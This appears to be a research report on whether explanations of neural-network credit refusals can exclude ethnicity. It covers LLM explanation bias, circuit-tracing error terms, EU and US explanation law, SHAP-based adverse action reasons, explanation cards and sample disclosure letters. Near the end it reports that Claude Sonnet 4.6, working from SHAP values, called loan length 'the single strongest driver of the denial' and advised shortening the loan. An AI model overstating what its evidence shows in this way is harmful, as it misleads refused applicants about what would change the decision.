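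It is less clear whether explanations differ in quality between ethnic groups. Veldanda compared 400 pairs of explanations for people who differed only in a demographic attribute and found that their lengths differed by an average of 30 words. The differences on all eight measures of style and content were significantly above zero, but they were absolute differences, which can never be negative, so ordinary variation in wording could produce the same result. The study did not compare pairs of names from the same group, which would have shown how large that variation is. When Veldanda kept track of which group received more, explanations for racial minorities were only 2.2 words shorter on average, which was not significant. Women received explanations 17 words longer than men's, and people with Muslim names received fewer distinct reasons than those with Christian names, though only 40 pairs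 tested religion.

### A substitute for the network's computation on one prompt

Since neither highlights nor written reasons can exclude a criterion, researchers have tried to describe the computation itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that builds a more interpretable substitute for a language model's computation on one prompt. In each layer of the model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs using a large collection of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what activates them, such as the start of an acronym.

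A feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the MLP's true output $y^\ell$ is the sum of the features' contributions and an error:

$$y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}+\varepsilon^\ell.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and the weights $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ convert them into contributions to layer $\ell$. The error $\varepsilon^\ell$ is what the features do not reproduce. The local replacement model adds this error as a fixed correction at every position and layer and holds the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, so it gives exactly the same output as the original model.

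The correction guarantees this exact match, so the match, like SHAP's local accuracy, is not a sign of insight. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) on only about 50% of test prompts. They also caution that an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

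The researchers draw the result as a graph in which arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Two gaps in the graph matter for any claim that a criterion played no part in the decision. First, the error terms appear as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. If the applicant's name affected the decision through something the features missed, the graph would show an error node contributing to "reject" but no arrow from the name to that node. Second, the graph does not explain the attention patterns. If the name made the model attend more closely to a missed payment, the graph could show the missed payment leading to the refusal and leave out the name.

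### How much the substitute leaves out

The part that transcoders fail to capture is still large. The best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) left 27% of the variation in Qwen3-8B-Base's MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over the model's 36 layers. The share was around 40% in the five hardest middle layers.

The graph's completeness score was 0.902, which means that about 10% of the direct input to its nodes, weighted by their importance, came from error nodes. Its replacement score was 0.617, which means that about 62% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, while the other 38% began at error nodes. The error share is larger in the replacement score because errors build up over several steps. If 10% of the input came from errors at each step, only 59% of the influence would remain after tracing back five steps.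 *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports better scores for two smaller models, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement.

The transcoder also has a limit like LIME's cap on $K$. It has more than a million features but keeps only the 360 with the largest estimated contributions at each position in the text. A feature that responds to ethnicity could fall below the cut-off and still change a close decision. Its effect would then be included in the error term, with everything else the transcoder failed to reproduce.

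### Whether interventions can find a criterion in the error

If a feature appears to respond to ethnicity, researchers can suppress it in the original model and see whether the decision changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with such interventions and found that the effects generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that changes to a replacement model should have the same effect as changes to the original. Even if suppressing the feature doesn't change the refusal, ethnicity may still have acted through the error.

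The error, which is the part of the network's computation that the explanation does not capture, has no labelled features to suppress, and deleting all of it is too crude a test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes related circuits in which removing error nodes severely disrupted the model. This shows that the model needs the error, but not what information the error carries. A narrower test would run the same application under two names, record the errors from both runs and insert those from one run into the other. If the decision changed, the errors would contain information that depended on the name, though it could be about social class or age rather than ethnicity.

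Karvonen and Marks's edit can also remove information that a transcoder misses, because it acts on the model's full activations. It requires examples labelled by group, but no dictionary of features. A null result is still limited evidence, since the edit removes only one direction for race, which the researchers derived from Black and white examples. The model could represent another ethnicity differently, or spread information about race over several directions.

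The bank can test whether a different name would have changed the applicant's refusal without looking inside the model. It can change the name throughout the application and run the original model repeatedly on both versions. This comparison includes any effect through attention or the error terms. Internal interventions are useful when the bank needs to know whether a name, school or phrase mattered because of the ethnicity it suggested.

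## What the law requires a provider to explain

The law sets a minimum for what a bank must tell an applicant about its network's decision. In the European Union, this minimum comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them significantly. One of its recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR also forbids basing these decisions on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. A bank whose network took ethnicity as an input would therefore usually breach this ban, which is a more serious legal problem than an incomplete explanation.

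### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's credit, had found her creditworthiness insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company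 disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK went to court again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna also noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, whereas the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company's explanation apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

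The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

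### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

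A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The bank therefore could not satisfy the applicant's request by publishing its network's weights.

The word "actually" matters most for a letter based on a local surrogate, because such a letter describes an imitation of the network. The judgment does not mention surrogates or set a minimum fidelity. On its most natural reading, the bank may use a surrogate to find simple wording, but the wording must be true of the network. In the earlier example, the network used ethnicity and the letter gave postcode as the reason. That letter would fail this test, even though the surrogate matched the network on 96% of the neighbours.

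A letter with two reasons also doesn't seem enough to show which data the bank used, because the network takes about twenty inputs. If the bank has to list them all, the applicant can see from the list whether ethnicity is an input, but not whether the network used a proxy for it.

The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data "taken into account" would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if utilisation had been 60%. But the Court did not specify which data to vary. A bank could accurately report the effects of utilisation and credit history while leaving out ethnicity.

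If ethnicity is an input, a flip test counts as a variation in the data, so the applicant has a good argument for requesting its result. If it is not, the Court's wording does not cover it, and the applicant would have to ask about postcode or another suspected proxy. The suggested form of explanation also fails when ethnicity and another factor were each enough to cause the refusal, because the bank could truthfully report that changing ethnicity alone would have made no difference.

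According to the Court, if the company had never shown CK the profile it supplied to the phone operator, she could obtain it through her general right to see her own data. The company also had to explain how it had obtained the result it gave the operator, because the reason that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result was part of the logic involved. Similarly, a bank that computes its explanation on a later version of the network, or on a corrected copy of the applicant's file, may be explaining a decision it never made.

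The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if its recipient can verify its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered by describing what the explanation must contain. It gave CK no automatic right to the list of other people's scores, which the expert had proposed disclosing. An applicant is therefore entitled to an accurate explanation, but not necessarily to the information needed to check it.

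A data protection authority or a court may still be able to check it. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Data protection authorities also have the power to obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority that suspected a hidden criterion could use this power to ask the bank for its test results.

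### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply if a bank employee makes the final decision and uses the network's score only as advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, however, covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, whether or not a person is involved. People affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

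The duty falls on the deployer (the organisation using the system), which here is the bank. It covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's association, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant would normally rely on the GDPR to challenge a fully automated refusal. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment.

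It is less clear whether Article 86 already binds the bank. In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. For systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation does not amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general application date remained August 2026. Going by the text alone, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

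However, the bank could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" yet, because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that postponing the technical requirements for those systems was no reason to postpone a person's right to an explanation.

The bank has a stronger argument if it already uses the network. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts the bank from Article 86 until the network's design changes significantly. A recital describes the exemption mainly as covering the placing of systems on the market, which supports a narrower reading, but the article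 itself has no such limit. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Until a court settles these points, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 only as an additional ground.

Regulation 2026/1744 also affects how a bank can test for proxies, which is difficult without data on ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A bank therefore has less reason to claim that data protection law prevents a proxy test, although the provision for deployers states that it creates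 no obligation to run one.

Equality bodies can also request documentation kept under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must obtain the documents from the bank if necessary. Much of the useful documentation depends on the postponed requirements, so these requests may yield little before December 2027.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

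A proposed reform of the GDPR, part of the Digital Omnibus package, has not yet changed the right to an explanation. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council was then about to begin negotiations with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

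Article 22 defines the automated decisions that the right to an explanation covers. If lawmakers narrowed that definition, fewer people could ask for the logic involved. The European Commission had proposed changing the article, but a Council draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

Other proposals concern access requests. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge for them, according to *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's position also aims to protect trade secrets. Depending on the final wording, that could strengthen a bank's grounds for withholding details, but for now the case-by-case balancing in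 the Dun & Bradstreet judgment stands.

### The principal reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons", whether or not the lender uses a computer. Regulation B sets out the details.

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for the notice in the legislative history. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and to help people improve their applications or correct errors. A notice that gave an innocuous reason when the real one was ethnicity would defeat the first purpose.

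The official comments on Regulation B require the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. This is closer to a duty of completeness than anything in the European rules, but it covers only principal reasons. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough.

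The comments do not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. They describe two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's score on each factor either with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or with the average among all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Utilisation | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 15 |
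| Average at or just above the pass mark | 20 | 18 |
| Average among all applicants | 25 | 40 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls short by 10 points on utilisation and 3 on credit history. Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 15 points on utilisation and 25 on credit history. If the notice gave only one reason, the comparison group would determine whether that reason was utilisation or credit history, even though the network and the file were the same.

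In 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that circular in 2025, along with a second one from 2023 and much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the Act's requirements or the official comments. A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons, but it has less guidance on how to find them.

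### A joint effect that the notice leaves out

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP, and the bank later applied to patent the procedure. The method groups related inputs into factors and uses SHAP to divide among them the difference in score between the applicant and a reference profile that the bank would approve. The factors with the largest shares are given as the reasons.

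Shanklin and colleagues show how this can leave out the factors that would help an applicant most. Their example measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

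SHAP divides the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation receive 2 each. To see what this means for a decision, suppose that the reference profile has log-odds of −6 and that the bank refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 50%. The applicant's log-odds are then 3.5, which is a risk of 97%:

| Factor | SHAP value | Reduction from correcting it alone | Risk after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
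| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 62% |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 38% |

A notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Correcting both would lead to an approval, but correcting only one would not. Correcting either of the two omitted factors would be enough by itself. If the credit file contained a mistake about utilisation, one of the omitted factors, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

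The same arithmetic can keep ethnicity out of the notice. Suppose the joint effect of 4 comes from high utilisation combined with minority ethnicity, rather than with a short history. Ethnicity would then have a SHAP value of 2 and would not appear in the notice, even though changing it in a flip test would turn the refusal into an approval. If the reference profile belonged to the same minority, ethnicity's value would be zero, because switching to the applicant's ethnicity would change nothing. Utilisation would receive the whole 4 and become the first reason in the notice.

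Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither factor any weight. SHAP would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against relying on SHAP without further justification, but they do not propose a replacement. A lender could calculate both rankings and examine any factor near the top of either. The ban on leaving out a principal reason offers limited protection as long as lenders can choose what makes a reason "principal".

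The reference profile is easier to choose. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know why the bank refused the application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, with each input at the 75th percentile.

### Proxies after the 2026 rule

American law still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, whatever the notice contains. But its protection against unintended proxies is now weaker. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under that test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need and no less harmful means could reasonably meet that need as well.

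The CFPB's new rule changing Regulation B includes an official comment that covers neutral criteria only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes this comment. Its publisher, the National Consumer Law Center, opposes the rule, but the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the rule's content in the same way. The rule did not change the requirements for adverse action notices.

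This makes the wording of an exclusion claim more important. Under the CFPB's reading, a proxy that nobody intended the network to learn no longer violates the Act. A bank could therefore truthfully write that it complied with Regulation B while its network still used information about ethnicity. It is less clear whether the proxy counts as intentional if the bank's own tests reveal it and the bank keeps using the network.

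In a pending lawsuit described by NCLC, the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal court to annul the rule. Courts can also reject the CFPB's interpretation of the Act in individual cases. NCLC and Cooley both note that applicants may still be able to challenge unintended effects under state law and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other housing-related credit.

Massachusetts had already used state law against a lender's algorithm. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One of the inputs at issue was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. This rate describes the college rather than the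 applicant, and it can correlate with race because colleges differ in racial makeup.

A notice that named "school attended" would have been accurate if that input was a principal reason, but the applicant would not have learned from it that the input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Finding that out takes a comparison between groups, so the settlement required Earnest to set up fair lending tests and controls for its models. No court ruled on the allegations because the case settled.

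### Who bears the remaining doubt

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* that explanations cannot settle a discrimination claim in the EU either. They examined whether the results of post-hoc methods can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law and concluded that the methods "cannot guarantee the insights they generate". They consider the methods useful in many cases, but would not rely on them as the only safeguard of fair outcomes.

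The legal definitions support this conclusion. Direct discrimination requires a comparison that a surrogate can at best approximate, and no explanation of a single refusal can show the group disadvantage on which indirect discrimination depends.

Courts must still decide cases in which neither side can prove what the network did. Under Article 8 of the EU's Race Equality Directive, the person complaining must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate.

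A lack of transparency can help a complainant establish a presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system wholly lacked transparency and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could be one of the facts supporting a presumption.

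By analogy, a bank that gives the applicant a vague letter and withholds its tests takes a legal risk, particularly if the applicant can show a difference in refusal rates. An explanation that names ethnicity, or an obvious stand-in for it, could help raise a presumption of discrimination. An explanation that omits ethnicity is much weaker evidence for the bank. To rebut a claim of direct discrimination, the bank would need evidence such as flip tests, including tests for overdetermined refusals. To rebut a claim of indirect discrimination, it would have to disprove the disadvantage or objectively justify the practice.

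American disparate treatment law places more of the burden on the applicant, who must prove intentional discrimination and keeps that burden throughout the case. Courts often borrow a procedure from employment law in which the applicant presents an initial case, the lender states a legitimate reason for its decision, and the applicant must then show that this reason was a pretext. A lender can offer the reasons in its adverse action notice as its legitimate reasons, so an applicant may need access to the network to challenge them.

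The difference matters most when an explanation gives no information about the disputed criterion. If a court then found the evidence evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof would lose. That party would be the applicant in the American case and, once a presumption had arisen, the bank in the European one.

### No express duty to state what an explanation cannot exclude

None of these rules expressly requires the bank to tell the applicant which criteria its explanation does not rule out. The GDPR requires an account of what the bank actually did with the applicant's data, Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision, and Regulation B requires the principal reasons. A bank can meet each duty without reporting the surrogate's fidelity, the cap on the number of factors or the proxies it never tested.

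Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to disclose limits. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. But this requirement has been postponed, and the information goes to the bank, not the applicant. It also concerns the system's limitations, which differ from those of an explanation fitted to one of its decisions.

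The duties to be accurate restrict what a bank may add voluntarily. No rule described here requires the bank to say that ethnicity played no part in its decision. If it says this in answer to a GDPR request, the statement becomes part of its account of the procedure "actually applied", and a two-factor surrogate cannot support it. The bank could omit the statement, limit it to what a flip test established, or attach an explanation card that names the untested criteria, although these laws do not expressly require such a card.

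## Writing a disclosure that matches the evidence

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that a bank could use to tell an applicant what its explanation cannot rule out. An explanation card accompanies an ordinary explanation and states the region where it holds and the conclusions a reader may draw from it. The provider therefore has to work out those conclusions instead of leaving them to the applicant.

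### How a guarantee about a region becomes a sentence

In their opening example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older would not matter, but the bank's counterfactual explanation guarantees neither.

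The bank can check such assumptions by stating them mathematically. Let $f$ be the score, with higher values now favouring the applicant, $t$ the cut-off, $x_0$ the applicant's file and $x_C$ the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if it lies in a box, with lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ on the inputs, where every file gets an approval:

$$l<x_C<u\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\ge t\ \text{ for all } l<x<u.$$

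It is stable around the input if $x_0$ lies in a box where every file gets a refusal and the same change would reverse each one:

$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)\ \text{ for all } l<x<u.$$

Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither property is uninformative in the sense of their earlier theory, because it fixes the decision at only one point. Adding that higher savings would also work is not enough, because this covers only a line of files, and a random applicant almost surely does not fall on it. Applicants can fall inside a box, however, and the guarantee fixes the decision for everyone who does. The box may still be too small to be useful, so the card has to give the box's limits.

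### The loan card

With a decision tree, the bank can read the limits of the box directly from the model. A tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a decision. Everyone who meets the conditions on a path gets the same decision, so those conditions are the limits of the box. Günther and colleagues trained a tree on German credit data, used a search program to find a counterfactual, and turned the limits of the counterfactual's leaf into sentences.

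According to the resulting card, the system refused the loan because the applicant had no savings, and savings of 100 German marks would reverse the decision. This advice stays valid as long as savings are above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. The card also reads, "Your housing and possible other credits do not influence the prediction." A change in job or number of dependants might alter the prediction. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and advice.

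The sentence about housing is an exclusion claim, which a tree can support. If no question on the path to a leaf concerns housing, an applicant in that leaf's box could have any kind of housing without leaving the box. In general, a guarantee about a box rules out an input as a criterion within that box if the box covers all the input's possible values.

The card's wording is broader than this guarantee. The approving leaf can show that housing would not matter to a future application that meets the other conditions. Whether housing contributed to the refusal depends on the path to the refusing leaf, and the tree may use housing elsewhere. Suppose a bank's tree first refuses everyone with utilisation above 80%, then refuses any remaining applicant from an ethnic minority. A minority applicant with 95% utilisation reaches a leaf whose path tests only utilisation. A card based on that leaf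 could rule out ethnicity, but if the applicant lowered their utilisation to 80% or less, the tree would refuse the next application because of ethnicity. To rule out direct use of ethnicity anywhere in the tree, the bank must check every test in it, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The card can also reveal a criterion that the counterfactual omits. The counterfactual mentions only savings, but the card's limit of 26.5 years suggests that the tree uses age, which many laws protect. The limit is a reason to run a flip test on age, but it doesn't prove different treatment, because applicants on the other side of it may still get the same decision. The card is less helpful about other inputs because its list of features that might change the decision ends in "etc.", so a reader cannot tell whether an unlisted criterion is harmless or was left off.

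A neural network has no leaves as a decision tree does, and ordinarily every input feeds into its first layer, so the bank cannot rule out housing by finding a path without it. The bank would need a verifier to prove that the network approves every file in a proposed box, and the box would have to cover every kind of housing. A guaranteed limit on how fast the score changes could prove the same thing for a small box. If the bank instead sampled 3,000 files from the box and the network approved them all, the bank could state that the network would refuse at most about 0.1% of such files, but not that housing has no influence.

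### The SHAP card

The second card is for a doctor checking a heart disease prediction. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. If older patients have higher SHAP values for age, the doctor may conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values among similar patients rose with age, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age.

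To detect such cases, the card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. The researchers also vary each patient's age while holding the other inputs fixed, and record how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age.

For an exclusion claim, the dotted lines are more useful than the SHAP values because they summarise 50 direct tests. But even with a random sample, 50 unchanged decisions could occur if the true rate of change were about 6%. The method also varies an input only within the range found among the similar patients. The region on the published card contains only men, so the card cannot show what would happen if the patient's sex changed. If a bank's 50 most similar files all came from one ethnic group, the card would include no test of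 ethnicity. The bank should therefore test every value of a protected attribute, including values absent from the region.

### What the disclosure should contain

A card describes where an explanation holds, but an exclusion claim also needs direct tests. A bank could prepare its disclosure in six steps:

1. List all the network's inputs, the criteria the bank tested and the suspected proxies it did not test. State whether it tested the proxies separately or in combination.
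2. State whether the exclusion claim covers this case, the neighbourhood or the whole model, and whether it covers proxies.
3. Describe the neighbourhood. Give the local fidelity for everyone in it and for the relevant group, with the number of people behind each figure.
4. Report the direct tests, including those with the stated reasons removed. Give the number of files, the number of changed decisions and the 95% upper limit.
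5. State who ran the tests, on which version of the network, and whether anyone outside the bank could choose the test files.
6. State what remains possible, next to the claim that it limits.

The third step needs more than a percentage. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting and justifying the choices behind a faithfulness score: which inputs the evaluator compares, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how the evaluator combines the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 neighbours, the same comparisons give 97% fidelity when averaged over everyone but 25% for the minority.

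*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or state that more than one applies. Otherwise, an applicant who is told only one of three reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again.

The next table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports by itself. Ethnicity is an input unless otherwise noted.

| Evidence the bank holds | Strongest sentence it permits |
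|---|---|
| A surrogate that omits ethnicity | "Our explanation does not name ethnicity, but this does not show whether ethnicity mattered." |
| The same surrogate, with 97% fidelity and a group that makes up 4% of the neighbourhood | "The explanation matches our system on 97% of similar applications, but it could be wrong for up to 75% of those from your group." |
| A SHAP value of zero for ethnicity | "Ethnicity received no share of the difference between your score and the average, but it may still have affected the decision." |
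| A list of inputs without ethnicity | "The system did not receive your ethnicity, but it may have received information linked to it." |
| A flip test on the applicant's file, with no change | "Changing only your recorded ethnicity would not have changed this decision." |
| The same test repeated with each stated reason removed, with no change | "This would also have been true without the reasons we gave you." |
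| Flip tests on 300 random files, with no change | "Changing only ethnicity would change at most about 1% of our decisions, with 95% confidence." |
| A completed proof for a stated range of inputs | "Within these limits, changing only ethnicity never changes a decision." |
| Refusal rates by group, with legitimate factors held fixed | "Among applicants with similar values of these factors, refusal rates differed by this much, within this margin of error." |

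None of these permits the unqualified sentence "ethnicity played no part".

### Two letters for the same refusal

Suppose ethnicity is not one of the network's twenty inputs, and the bank finds that the two-factor explanation matches the network on 970 of 1,000 past applications with similar utilisation and credit history (the figures here are invented). Forty of the 1,000 applications came from people who had told the bank that they belonged to the applicant's ethnic group. The explanation matches the network on 38 of those 40, so the true disagreement rate for the group could be as high as 15%.

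The bank also tested the network directly. Lowering the applicant's utilisation to 60%, or lengthening the credit history to four years, turns the refusal into an approval. With the rest of the file unchanged, the network refuses the applicant in all 200 postcode districts where the bank lends. With utilisation at 60%, it approves the applicant in 188 districts, including the applicant's own, and refuses in the other 12. In a random sample of 300 other files, switching to a randomly chosen postcode changed six decisions, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such changes at about 4%. The bank has not tested any other possible proxy.

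In this letter, bold type marks the claims that go beyond the evidence:

> We refused your application because of your high credit utilisation and short credit history. **These were the only reasons.** Our explanation is **97% accurate**. We do not collect information on ethnicity, so **it played no part in the decision**. If you lower your utilisation to 60%, **we will approve your application**.

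The bank could write this instead:

> We refused your application because our automated system rated the risk of default as too high. It would have approved you if your credit utilisation had been 60% instead of 95%, or if your credit history had been four years long instead of 14 months. Other information in your file may also have counted against you. The system does not receive your ethnicity, but ethnicity could still have affected the decision because the system receives your postcode and other details that can hint at it. We tried your application with a postcode from every district where we lend, and the system refused it each time. With utilisation of 60%, it would have approved you at your address but refused you in 12 of the 200 districts, so postcode can affect applications like yours. We have not tested whether other details, such as your type of employer, time at your address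 and number of dependants, act as a stand-in for ethnicity, so we cannot rule out that they did so here, alone or together. Our own staff ran these tests on the version of the system that assessed you, and nobody outside the bank has checked them. You can ask us for the full results and for a list of the 20 items the system uses.

The letters differ in four main ways:

| Claim in the first letter | Problem | Change in the second letter |
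|---|---|---|
| "These were the only reasons" | The explanation could list only two factors | Mentions that other information may have counted |
| "97% accurate" | The figure is an average, and up to 15% of explanations could be wrong for the applicant's group | Leaves both figures to the full results |
| "it played no part in the decision" | The network may have used proxies | Separates direct use, the postcode test and the untested proxies |
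| "we will approve your application" | The test used an old file and one version of the network | States what the system would have done |

A bank that uses a language model to write its letters should check them for the same kinds of claims. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the length of a requested loan "the single strongest driver of the denial". It then advised the applicant that a shorter loan would be the most effective change. Claude was working from SHAP values, which do not show how changing the loan's length would affect the decision.

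### Whether caveats confuse applicants

The second letter is longer and may be harder to read, but applicants also misunderstand explanations that have no caveats. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people, most of them without technical training, accurate explanations of simple medical models. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

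| Explanation | Correct when it could settle the statement |
|---|---|
| Plot of how two inputs affect the prediction | 85% |
| Importance of each input | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

When the explanation could not settle whether the statement was true, participants did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. For two of the four explanations, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

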